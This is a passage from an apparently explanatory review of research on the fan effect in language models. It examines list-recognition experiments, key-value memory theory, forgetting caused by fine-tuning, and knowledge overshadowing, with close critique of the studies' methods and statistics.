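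Among the remaining absent items, both models gave "absent" a lower probability when the item was more typical, across a range of categories. Roberts and colleagues call these correlations significant because they exceed 0.3 in size, a conventional threshold for a correlation large enough to matter. This threshold does not measure how likely the result is to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.3 means typicality accounts for 9% of the variation in the probabilities.

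The results were different for items that were on the list. Mistral was more confident about typical items, and SOLAR showed no consistent pattern. RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed no significant correlation, although Llama-3 tended slightly in the same direction as Mistral and SOLAR. The researchers also checked whether the 50 copies disagreed more about typical items and found no significant correlation.

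### Anderson's facts in a prompt

Roberts and colleagues used only Mistral and SOLAR for the experiment with people and places. The prompt listed 26 facts about 16 people and 16 places in Anderson's arrangement. They drew the words at random from 20 occupations and 20 places for each trial, so that no particular word always had a high fan. They added "The Mechanic is in the Mall" to every list as an example of a present fact, and used a pilot in an airport as an example of an absent one. A question about a doctor in a park ended with "in the Park, the Doctor is".

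The table shows how the probability of the correct word changed as the fan rose.

| Model and type of item | More facts about the person | More facts about the place |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, absent | Lower | Lower, but less strongly |
| SOLAR, absent | Lower | Higher |
| Mistral, present | No significant change | No significant change |
| SOLAR, present | No significant change | No significant change |

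When the prompt had linked the doctor to more places, both models were less confident that the doctor was absent from another place. This is the study's best evidence for a fan effect. All four correlations for absent items were statistically significant, including the one between SOLAR's confidence and the fan of the place, which ran in the opposite direction. For present items, the paper first mentions a negative relation between SOLAR's confidence and the fan of the place, but then reports that no correlation was significant.

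Roberts and colleagues compare the difference between people and places with the human results of Radvansky and Zacks, who found less interference when several objects shared one place. Mistral's results match the human ones, but SOLAR's match only in part. The theory of mental models implies that the fan of the place should matter little, but it doesn't explain why SOLAR becomes more confident as that fan rises.

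The wording of the question may also matter. It names the place first and the person immediately before the answer, so a model may give more weight to the person only because of the position. As in the dispute over human attention, unequal weights would be enough to make one fan matter more than the other. An experiment that also used "the Doctor, in the Park, is" could separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

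The absent items also complicate the results. Twenty occupations and twenty places make 400 possible pairs, of which 26 are in the list and 230 are recombined foils. The other 144 contain a person or place that the list never mentions. Roberts and colleagues included items of this last kind and gave the missing word a fan of zero. A model can reject these items just because that word is not in the list. If the correlations included them, they could produce a negative correlation even in a model that treated fans of one, two and three alike. This could account for part of the effect of the person's fan, though not for SOLAR's reversed result with places.

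### Why the effect appeared only for absent items

Roberts and colleagues were surprised to find no fan effect for items that were on the list. They suggest that the effect depends on uncertainty. If an item is on the list, the model can find it in the prompt and answer with near certainty, but if the model doesn't find an item, it might have overlooked it. They compare this to asking someone whether a particular card is in a deck. Someone who finds the card is sure of the answer, but someone who doesn't will be more confident that it's absent if the card is unusual, because it would have been hard to miss.

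The explanation is plausible for a model whose prompt contains the whole list, but it does not fit the human fan effect very well. Anderson's participants also knew the facts with certainty, yet extra facts slowed their answers to targets.

One reason for the difference may be that a probability has little room to change near its maximum, while reaction times have no such ceiling. If the probability of "present" fell from 0.999 to 0.990 as the fan rose, the drop would be hard to see in a plot, even though the log-odds would fall from 6.9 to 4.6. The models could therefore have a fan effect on present items that hardly shows up in the measure Roberts and colleagues used.

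Global matching offers another explanation for both of Mistral's results with the category lists. A robin resembles many of the listed birds, which adds to its total match whether or not it is on the list. This should make "present" more probable for a robin that is on the list and "absent" less probable for one that isn't, and Mistral showed both changes. The explanation based on uncertainty accounts for the result with absent items, but it does not predict that the model will be more confident about typical items that are present.

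A longer list could help decide between the two explanations. If certainty hides the effect, a list long enough to make the model miss some targets should reveal it. Roberts and colleagues proposed this test but could not run it, because no category had enough items with human typicality ratings. Cao and colleagues later gave GPT-4.1 far longer lists of invented facts, and it still made most of its errors on foils.

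### Cut-offs and related models

The noise floors are probably the weakest part of the analysis. Roberts and colleagues chose them after seeing the data, and the values differ between models, between present and absent items, and between experiments. In the experiment with people and places, Mistral's floors were 0.3 for absent items and 0.4 for present items, while SOLAR's were 0.45 and 0.4. The researchers justify the floors by arguing that low probabilities add noise that obscures the effect.

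Removing low values of the quantity under study can reverse a result. Suppose that a model gives "absent" a probability of 0.60 for every typical bird that is missing from the list. For unusual birds, it gives 0.80 half of the time and 0.20 the other half, an average of 0.50. Overall, the model is less confident about the unusual birds. But a cut-off at 0.35 removes the values of 0.20 and raises the average for unusual birds to 0.80, so the model appears to be more confident about them, as the hypothesis predicts.

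The cut-offs don't reliably select correct answers either. If "absent" has a probability of 0.40 and "present" has 0.55, the model favours the wrong answer for an absent item, yet the item clears Mistral's floor of 0.35. Comparing the two probabilities would have identified the correct answers without any cut-off. It would also have shown whether, when "absent" becomes less probable, "present" becomes more probable or some unrelated word that could continue the sentence does.

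The choice of models also limits the result. Only two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, showed the effect, and they are not independent because SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral. Roberts and colleagues used only these two in the experiment with people and places, so it can't show how common a direct fan effect was among models of that period. They suggest that Mistral may behave more like humans because of additional training with sliding-window attention, a form of attention that reaches back only a limited distance in the text, but with so few models this is a guess.

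The p-values of 0.01 or less in the experiment with people and places do not show that the effect is large. With 1,000 independent observations, a correlation of about 0.08 would reach that level, even though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

### Can a probability stand in for a reaction time?

The main support for using probabilities in place of reaction times comes from research on typicality. Misra and colleagues gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measured the probability of "bird". They assumed that a model gives more plausible sentences a higher probability, which they acknowledge is not always true. The correlations between these probabilities and Rosch's typicality ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A simple program that only counted sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as some of the smaller neural models, so part of the agreement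 may come from common phrases.

Roberts and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 50 copies of each model. Typicality accounted for at most about 20% of the variation in the category's probability, even for categories that were common in the training text. Models that predict the next word, as nearly all current ones do, matched people less closely than models that fill in a missing word.

Later studies also found limited agreement. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which tested models on Italian categories, describes the earlier correlations as only moderate. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human typicality judgments with the internal representations of more than 40 models, using 1,049 items from three classic studies. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models.

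Even good agreement on typicality would only be indirect evidence about reaction times. If typicality correlated at 0.7 with people's speed and at 0.4 with a model's probabilities, the correlation between speed and probability could still lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93. Researchers need to compare speed and probability on the same questions.

Some of the researchers behind the fan study moved towards such a comparison. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used 38 survey questions without a correct answer and compared the models' uncertainty with how much people disagreed. One of the best measures was how evenly a model spread its probability over its ten most likely tokens, although it worked less well in larger models. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports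 that several uncertainty measures correlate strongly with disagreement among people on multiple-choice questions. But disagreement is not a substitute for reaction time, because a question can divide a population even if each person answers it quickly.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared models' uncertainty with people's answers and response times. They tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Mistral and Llama, on 421 general knowledge questions that older adults had answered. On multiple-choice questions, the models' uncertainty was related to how people's answers were divided, but only some models and measures showed a relation to response times. When the models had to produce the answer themselves, uncertainty correlated significantly with response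 times in only one model, and that correlation disappeared when the researchers excluded the text after the answer.

These results make it hard to treat a drop in the probability of "absent" as equivalent to a human delay. They don't rule out that equivalence for lists in a prompt, because the researchers asked about facts from training and didn't vary fan. Settling the question would require reaction times and model probabilities for the same person-place lists. Until then, it is safer to describe Roberts and colleagues' finding as an effect on the model's confidence.

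### From lower confidence to wrong answers

A drop in confidence leads to a wrong answer only if it is large enough. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be weak compared with the probabilities themselves, and that it is unclear whether models fail at recall as a fan effect would predict.

Their analysis could not have answered this question, because the researchers tried to exclude incorrect answers. Those include the list-test error that most resembles a hallucinated association, which is accepting a recombined foil, such as the doctor in the wrong park. The researchers found a sign of interference that might precede such errors, but they did not measure how often the errors occur or whether a higher fan makes them more common.

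Roberts and colleagues also warn that models may have more trouble judging whether an item is on a list if the item is frequent in the training data. But their experiments varied typicality and did not measure frequency. In the 2023 study, the same group found no correlation between an item's typicality and how often it occurred in the training text of BERT, an older model. The warning may still be right, but it needs separate evidence.

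Moore and colleagues cited the fan study in 2025 as an example of human-like uncertainty in models, without criticising or retesting it. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy directly and found that GPT-4.1 did worse when each person and place had two facts instead of one. Llama-3-8B and a later version of Mistral showed a similar trend, although the researchers ran each condition only once on these two models.

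## GPT-4.1 tested with one to twenty associations per item

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether fan leads to wrong answers. They posted their study in September 2025 and later added a much longer experiment. They put lists of facts in the prompt of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and counted the targets it missed and the recombined foils it accepted. Both experiments vary the number of facts per cue, so they test the fan effect itself rather than interference between similar words.

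### One location or two

The first experiment gave the model 32 sentences, each placing a person in a location. In one condition, 32 people and 32 locations appeared once each. In the other, 16 people and 16 locations appeared twice each, which raised every fan to two without lengthening the list. The model then answered 64 questions in random order, half about targets and half about recombined foils. In an earlier version of the study, all the questions about targets came first, so a model could have detected the order.

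Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5%, or from about one error every two runs to five or six errors per run. D-prime fell from about 4.1 to 3.1. False alarms alone could account for this drop. A run with 32 hits and five or six false alarms has a d-prime of 3.0 to 3.2, if we count half an error for the perfect hit rate. With the same correction, a perfect run has a d-prime of only 4.3. The result for a fan of one is therefore close to the test's maximum, so the real difference between the conditions may be larger.

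D-prime is also hard to interpret when the hit rate is at its maximum. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment where models had to distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. All the models recognised their own pairs perfectly, so differences in d-prime came only from false alarms. If a model becomes more likely to answer yes, its false alarms increase but its hit rate cannot, so d-prime falls even when the model's ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart has not changed.

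Llama-3-8B and Mistral show a similar trend, but each was run only once per condition. At 80% accuracy, for example, two runs of 64 questions could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance.

GPT-4.1's d-prime also declined as Cao and colleagues lengthened the list a few pairs at a time, although it stayed higher for a fan of one than for a fan of two. In well-controlled experiments on people, list length has little or no effect on recognition, so the model may be more sensitive than people to the amount of material.

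### From one location to twenty

The longer experiment used invented names for objects and locations, so the model could not know anything about them from training. It tested seven fan levels (1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 20). Each level had its own 20 objects and 20 locations, and the list stated each fact once. At a fan of 20, every object was in 20 locations, for a total of 400 facts. Each run contained 980 facts across all levels and 980 foils. Five runs, each with new names, gave 9,800 questions.

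The hit rate stayed between 97.0% and 98.8% at every fan level. The false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, so at the highest fan GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than chance on foils. With equal numbers of targets and foils, overall accuracy would fall from about 91% to 73%. Roberts and colleagues had also found a fan effect only for absent items, but in weaker models and only in the models' confidence.

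These accepted foils are not quite hallucinated associations, because the objects do not exist and the question supplies the false pair. A yes/no test can't show whether the model would produce such a pair unprompted.

Something besides fan also made foils hard to reject. In the first experiment, accuracy at a fan of one was 99.1%, so the false-alarm rate was at most 1.8%. In the longer experiment, the rate at the same fan was 16.9%. On the d-prime scale, this difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the whole rise from a fan of one to a fan of 20. The longer experiment had many more facts and questions, and it used invented names. The names are probably not the reason, since replacing people and places with random strings of letters and numbers did little to hurt GPT-4.1's performance in another test.

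### How the evidence moved

Cao and colleagues also recorded the log-odds of "old" against "new" for each question. To calculate the hit and false-alarm rates in the longer experiment, they counted positive log-odds as "old" and negative log-odds as "new", instead of using the word the model printed.

As fan increased, target scores stayed high, while foil scores rose towards zero and many became positive. At a fan of one, about five out of six foils had a negative score. At a fan of 20, the median foil score was just above zero, so the model gave "old" a slightly higher probability than "new" for a typical pair it had never read. The foil scores also spread out, so a higher fan did not raise them all by the same amount.

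Because of this spread, ordinary d-prime is not quite the right measure, as it assumes that targets and foils vary equally. The researchers therefore also calculated an index that allows for unequal variation:

dₐ = (mean of targets − mean of foils) / √[(variance of targets + variance of foils) / 2]

Both measures were lower at a fan of 20 than at their peak, but neither fell steadily. Part of the reason may be that small changes in a hit rate near 100% have a large effect on d-prime. An increase in hits from 97.0% to 98.8% raises d-prime by 0.38, enough to offset a rise in false alarms from 16.9% to 28%.

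It is also unclear whether the model became worse at telling targets from foils or just more willing to say yes. With hits at 98% throughout, the observed rise in false alarms would lower d-prime from about 3.0 to 2.0. If the model had only become more willing to say yes, d-prime would have stayed at 3.0 and the hit rate would have risen to 99.9%. The hit rate did not rise, which suggests worse discrimination, but this inference depends on a difference of less than two percentage points. If GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the targets for an unrelated reason, such as misreading an invented name, the hit rate could not have reached 99.9%.

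Results barely differed between a fan of one and a fan of two, although the same increase had lowered accuracy in the first experiment. This could be noise, because the level with a fan of one had only 20 facts per run, or about 100 foils in total, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction. Errors caused by the long context could also have hidden a small effect of the second fact.

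### Errors that grew during the test

False alarms rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% late in the test, while hits stayed near their maximum. This increase was larger than the change from the lowest fan to the highest. All the questions in a run shared one context, which grew with every question, so the prompt for the last question contained nearly two thousand earlier ones.

If each fan level is spread evenly over the test, this trend raises all the false-alarm rates together and can't by itself create a difference between levels. But the questions mention some objects more often than others. An object with a fan of one comes up in about two questions, one about the target and one about a foil, while an object with a fan of 20 comes up in about 40. By the end of the test, counting the list, the model has read the first object's name about three times and the second's about 60 times.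 If each mention makes a name more familiar, the test widens the gap in familiarity that the list created.

Researchers could avoid this by asking each question in a fresh context that contains only the list. People would remember the earlier questions, but a language model can restart from the same prompt as often as needed. It would be easier to check whether the fan effect is already present in the first hundred questions of each run.

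### Fan or repetition

The main difficulty is that an object's fan and the number of times it appears increase together. The list states each fact once, so an object with a fan of 20 appears 20 times and one with a fan of one appears only once. The false alarms may have increased because the object had many different locations or because its name was repeated so often, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

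*Memory for items and associations* (Buchler, Light and Reder, 2008) separated the number of pairs a word appears in from the number of times people see it. Participants saw word pairs for four seconds each. Some words appeared in five different pairs and others in one pair shown five times, so participants saw both kinds of word five times. They then had to say whether a pair was original, rearranged or contained new words. The table gives the results of the second experiment, which had 30 participants.

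| How people studied the words | Original pairs called original | Rearranged pairs called original |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, shown once | 45% | 6% |
| One pair, shown five times | 84% | 12% |
| Five different pairs, shown once each | 53% | 26% |

The difference between 6% and 12% was not statistically significant. Repeating a pair had little effect on false alarms, but spreading the same number of repetitions over five pairs more than doubled them. People also took longer to reject rearranged words from repeated pairs than from overlapping ones. Buchler and colleagues think participants remembered a word's true partner and used it to rule out the false one.

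A similar control would work for language models. In the following design, each object appears the same number of times in the last three conditions, and the lists in those conditions are equally long if they use the same number of objects.

| Condition | Different locations per object | Times the list states each fact | Mentions of each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated fact | 1 | 20 | 20 |
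| Some of both | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Many facts | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The fan of the locations would have to change in the same way. If false alarms were as common for repeated facts as for many different facts, repetition would be enough to explain the result. If they rose from the second row to the fourth, the number of different facts would matter in its own right. Some ambiguity would remain because a fact that the list states 20 times may also be easier to retrieve, which could help the model reject a foil.

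The small number of names at each level is another problem. Twenty objects and twenty locations allow only 400 pairs, and the list includes more of them as the fan rises.

| Fan | Facts in the list | Share of the 400 pairs that are true | Pairs left for foils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 380 |
| 2 | 40 | 10% | 360 |
| 3 | 60 | 15% | 340 |
| 4 | 80 | 20% | 320 |
| 7 | 140 | 35% | 260 |
| 12 | 240 | 60% | 160 |
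| 20 | 400 | 100% | 0 |

With a fan of 12, there are 240 facts but only 160 false pairs available as foils. With a fan of 20, there are no false pairs, because every object is in every location. If the test had as many different foils as facts at these levels, some foils must have combined words from different levels or included words that were not in the list, so they would not be quite the same kind of foil as those at the lower levels.

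The model may also say yes because most pairs among the names with a fan of 12 are true, as the third column shows. If it cannot find a pair in the prompt, it can still reasonably guess that the pair is there. Such guesses would produce more false alarms at higher fans even without competition between memories. With 40 objects and 40 locations, a fan of 20 would give 800 true pairs and 800 false ones. Keeping the share of true pairs at 5% would require 400 objects, 400 locations and a list of 8,000 facts.

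### Global matching or ACT-R

Cao and colleagues argue that their results fit global matching better than ACT-R. The evidence for targets stayed high, whereas ACT-R predicts that it would fall, and the evidence for foils rose, as global matching predicts. But they also write that finding the effect mainly in foils agrees closely with rational analysis and ACT-R, which is hard to reconcile with their argument for global matching.

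The researchers have not fitted either model to the data. They plan to do so using the log-odds of the individual questions. Until then, the evidence for global matching is the direction of the changes.

High scores for targets do not rule out ACT-R. If the object and the location share attention equally, raising both fans from one to 20 lowers a fact's activation by ln(20), or 3.0. If log-odds follow activation one for one and start at 8, they would fall to 5, and the model would still give "old" a probability of more than 99%. Testing ACT-R therefore requires checking whether the targets' log-odds fell by about 3.

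The false alarms don't clearly count against ACT-R either. King and Anderson's participants accepted more foils when other facts connected the two words, and at a fan of 20 such connections are everywhere. ACT-R needs an extra assumption to explain how these connections produce false alarms, but global matching needs one too. The simplest form of global matching predicts that the hit rate will approach 100%, but GPT-4.1 kept missing one to three percent of the targets.

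The control for repetition would also help here. If each statement leaves its own trace, simple global matching predicts equally many false alarms for repeated facts and for many facts, because a foil has the same number of partial matches in both conditions. This prediction fails in people. Buchler and colleagues also simulated REM, a more elaborate global-matching model, and it predicted the hit rates in the wrong order. Its predictions were 86% for words in five different pairs and 69% for repeated pairs, whereas people scored 53% and 84%. SAC, a model that stores words separately from their associations and divides activation among the associations, predicted the right order. These results are a reason not to choose global matching based on an experiment without that control, though they don't show that GPT-4.1 works like SAC.

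### Repeating one fact

Cao and colleagues also tested fact frequency by repeating one fact in the list of 32 so that it appeared two or five times. The model recognised the other facts as well as before. In human recognition, too, strengthening some items doesn't affect memory for the rest.

However, the test provides little evidence about facts that share a cue. With a fan of one, the repeated fact shares no word with any other. With a fan of two, it shares its person with one fact and its location with another, so 29 of the remaining 31 facts are unrelated to it. Even if the repetition had worsened the results for both related facts, the average would have changed only slightly. Researchers would have to report the results for related facts separately to find out whether a frequently stated fact interferes with others about the same person.

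### Related words that were not in the list

The last test relevant to hallucinated associations uses single words. GPT-4.1 read 120 words from eight themed lists, each of which left out the word connecting the others. One list might contain "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" but not "sleep". The model wrongly recognised 11.4% of these missing words, or about one per test, compared with 5.3% of unrelated words. The words have no studied partners, so the result concerns similarity of meaning rather than fan.

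People make this mistake far more often, wrongly recognising the missing word about 55% of the time, according to *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026). In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B made no such errors, although the missing words lay among the listed ones in its internal representations. They conclude that the model avoids the mistake by checking the list in its prompt.

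An experiment on hybrid models supports the idea that exact lookup protects against such errors. These models combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let the models read a short list, then deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state before asking about the list. With both intact, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 accepted none of the related words. With only the recurrent state, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 accepted 87% of them but only 10% of unrelated words.

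The same state also led to recombination errors. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", the models sometimes accepted "sunlight", which was not in it. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such words, compared with 18% when only the first part had been in the list and 5% when only the second part had. The state apparently preserved the parts without reliably recording which ones belonged together. A model that relied on this kind of familiarity for a long list would accept recombined words.

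It is unknown whether GPT-4.1 does so, because OpenAI has not published its architecture. Deleting one of the records also puts a hybrid model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Afendulev and colleagues used lists of no more than 12 words, in which attention could easily find any word, whereas GPT-4.1 had to search through hundreds of facts with overlapping names.

### Error rates of people and the model

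Cao and colleagues set their results beside two older experiments on people. The table adds the experiment by Buchler and colleagues.

| Experiment | Fan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, longer experiment | 1 to 20 | 97–99% throughout | 17% to 53% |
| Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977 | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| Reder and Ross, 1983 | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
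| Buchler and colleagues, 2008 | 1 to 5 | 45% to 53% | 6% to 26% |

False alarms rose with fan in every case. People's hit rates fell in one experiment and did not fall consistently in the others, so GPT-4.1's stable hits are within the range of human results. The rates themselves are not comparable because people studied much shorter lists and had to rely on memory, while the model had the whole list in its prompt. Buchler and colleagues also offered five answers instead of two.

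In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's d-prime fell by about 1.0 when the fan rose from one to two. For Wickelgren and Corbett's participants, it fell from 3.92 to 2.45, a drop of nearly 1.5. Cao and colleagues conclude that interference affects language models less than it affects people. But GPT-4.1's d-prime at a fan of one was already close to the test's upper limit, which may have made its drop look smaller than it was.

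### What is known about newer models

GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of 2026, and it answers without reasoning first. A model that writes out intermediate steps could search the list for all of an object's locations and compare them with the question. No one appears to have published a fan experiment on the newer models, so it is unknown how much this would help.

Two studies from 2026 report related retrieval failures. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* attributes the failure of an agent that stored what it learned in a knowledge base to the fan effect. As the base grew, similarity search stopped returning the newest entries, and the researchers ended the experiment at the 28th problem. They did not vary the fan, and the fault lay in the search of an external store. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B retrieved a fact from its prompt almost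 perfectly among fewer than 100 competing items and almost never among more than 200. That model is small and dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 handled far more facts, at least when they were true.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of current models in *When Context Changes*. They repeatedly changed the value of a variable, such as a person's preferred diet, and asked for the latest one. This links one variable to many values, much as a doctor is linked to many places. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were earlier values of the right variable. Prompts of equal length without such changes caused almost no errors, so length alone does not explain the wrong answers.

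Larger models could handle more changes. After 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 cases even when it reasoned briefly, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly. Models from 2026 still made many errors on more complicated histories. The researchers gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 places and asked where the items ended up. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Claude's 22 failures came from reaching its output length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final positions.

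Guo and colleagues explain the simpler errors by competition for attention. If the current value and k old ones match the question equally well, the current value gets only 1/(k + 1) of the attention among them, just as each of N facts gets 1/N in a fan experiment. The tasks differ, however, because the old values were once correct and the model has to work out which value came last. In a fan experiment, all the facts about the doctor remain true, and the error is to accept a place that the list never linked to the doctor. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the logs also involve following a long chain of moves, which would be difficult even if each item had only one competitor.

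## Training experiments: when facts written into the weights interfere

The experiments with lists don't show whether facts stored in a model's weights interfere with one another. To test this, researchers have to train a model on new facts and check whether its other answers change.

### A matrix that adds up its facts

The simplest account of in-weights memory is a single matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Kohonen proposed this kind of memory in 1972, and according to *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), Pike later used it to explain a range of findings about human memory. A list of numbers called a key stands for each subject, and another list stands for each answer. To store a fact, the memory multiplies every number of the answer by every number of the key and adds the products to the matrix. With *k* for keys and *u* for answers, the matrix is:

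W = Σᵢ uᵢ kᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all stored facts. To retrieve an answer, the memory multiplies the matrix by the subject's key and compares the result with each possible answer. The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is:

score(y, x) = u_y · W k_x = Σᵢ (u_y · uᵢ) × (kᵢ · k_x)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. For two keys of length one, this gives the key overlap, which is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Every stored fact therefore contributes to every score, and a new fact raises the score of its answer for another subject in proportion to the overlap between the two keys.

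Suppose the matrix stores the fact that Milan is in Italy, and we add an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece. Milan's key is (1, 0) and Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The answer vectors are (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 1) for Greece, so they do not overlap.

| Facts in the matrix | Score of Italy for Milan | Score of Greece for Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Milan only | 1.0 | 0 |
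| Milan and Bergadena | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Milan, Bergadena and a second Greek town with the same overlap | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Milan and a Greek town whose key overlaps by only 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, softmax gives Italy a probability of 73% before the first new fact and 55% after it. Adding a second similar town makes Greece the more probable answer for Milan. With an overlap of 0.1, this would take eleven new towns in Greece.

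Interference in the scores does not have to cause errors. According to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), the noise grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs and shrinks as the keys get longer, so reliable recall requires roughly no more pairs than there are numbers in a key. But picking the best of several known answers tolerates more noise than reproducing an answer exactly. In simulations reported in *TANSAR* (2026), a matrix still picked the right answer at least 98% of the time with four times that limit, even though similar keys made the interference more than four times as strong.

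### Invented towns and real cities

The invented place name Bergadena comes from an experiment by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which means that they trained it further after its main training, to teach it which country each of many invented places was in. In one condition, the names recombined pieces of real place names, as Bergadena does with Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In both, the researchers assigned each place a real country at random. They then asked the model about real places that the fine-tuning had not mentioned and whose countries it had reliably known before.

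The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, at every scale from 1,000 to 1,000,000 facts. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on the known places fell 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the loss depended on the place names.

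This result counts against two other explanations. If fine-tuning had simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knew the fact, or if the new facts had used up its storage, random identifiers should have done about as much damage as realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

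| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses rise with key overlap at each step, as the matrix predicts. Kaplan and colleagues derive a version of the formula for real training, in which each step adds only a small multiple of the new fact and also lowers the answers to which the model currently assigns high probability. The effect on another subject is still proportional to the key overlap. Over many new facts, the risk of forgetting rises with the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap, and falls with the correct answer's earlier lead over the alternatives.

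The margin may explain why accuracy fell more for less secure knowledge. In a separate experiment with real facts, accuracy fell by about 21 points for facts the model had recalled correctly under only some wordings of the prompt, and by about 13 points for facts it had always recalled correctly. Poorly learned facts may be more vulnerable to fan in people, too.

The formula is less accurate when both the number of facts and the overlap change. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names give 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. The identifiers should have caused more forgetting than the names, but they caused less than half as much. Perhaps the similarity scores include a component that all representations in the model share, which would overstate how similar the identifiers are to cities. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as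 qualitative. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed, whereas the representations of known places shifted during training.

In a model that is too small for its data, later facts can also erase earlier ones about very different subjects. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 30 million parameters on the longitudes of Chinese companies and then on book authors. The model recalled 20.9% of the longitudes after the first round and none after the second. It could not hold even the first set of facts, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B learned a million new facts completely. Key overlap may therefore matter most when a model has spare capacity.

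### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting with self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and kept a frozen copy. For the rest of training, they penalised the model when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. In the experiment with real facts, this cut forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty. In a test with 10,000 realistic invented names, forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3.

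A penalty on changes to the weights did not help with the invented names. A penalty on only the 76 most probable tokens worked as well as one on the whole vocabulary, while a penalty on 76 random tokens made no difference. This suggests that the forgetting comes from competition among plausible answers, such as other countries for Milan. The results also show that one model can hold both the old and new facts.

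A model that places Milan in Greece has hallucinated an association, since both places are real and nothing in its training supports the link. But Kaplan and colleagues count every wrong answer to a previously correct question as a hallucination, so their totals do not show how often the wrong country came from a similar invented town.

The experiment also does not test the fan effect, because each invented place had only one fact and so a fan of one, as did the similar words in Link and colleagues' second experiment. The countries' fan did rise, since a million new places add thousands of facts to each country, but this happened in both conditions and caused almost no forgetting with random identifiers. A high fan for the answer therefore seems to matter little when the question starts from the place. The experiment did not test what happens when a model learns many facts about one place,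 such as twenty facts about Milan.

### When the more frequent answer wins

Two facts can also interfere because their cues share words. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which the answer to a frequent fact displaces the answer to a rarer one. In one example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model gave "North Korea" more weight than "singer" and falsely linked Kim Jong Un with singing.

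The main experiment used artificial statements built from random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could affect the results. The statements came in two groups that shared part of their wording but led to different answers. A natural-language equivalent would be "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day". If the model answers "Year" after "Happy Groundhog", the frequent fact has overshadowed the rare one. The researchers divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model recalled the frequent facts correctly.

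They varied three things:

- **Relative popularity** is the number of statements with the frequent answer for each statement with the rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- **Relative length** is the length of the whole cue divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so its relative length is 7.
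- **Model size** ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

The error rate rose with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the law is:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

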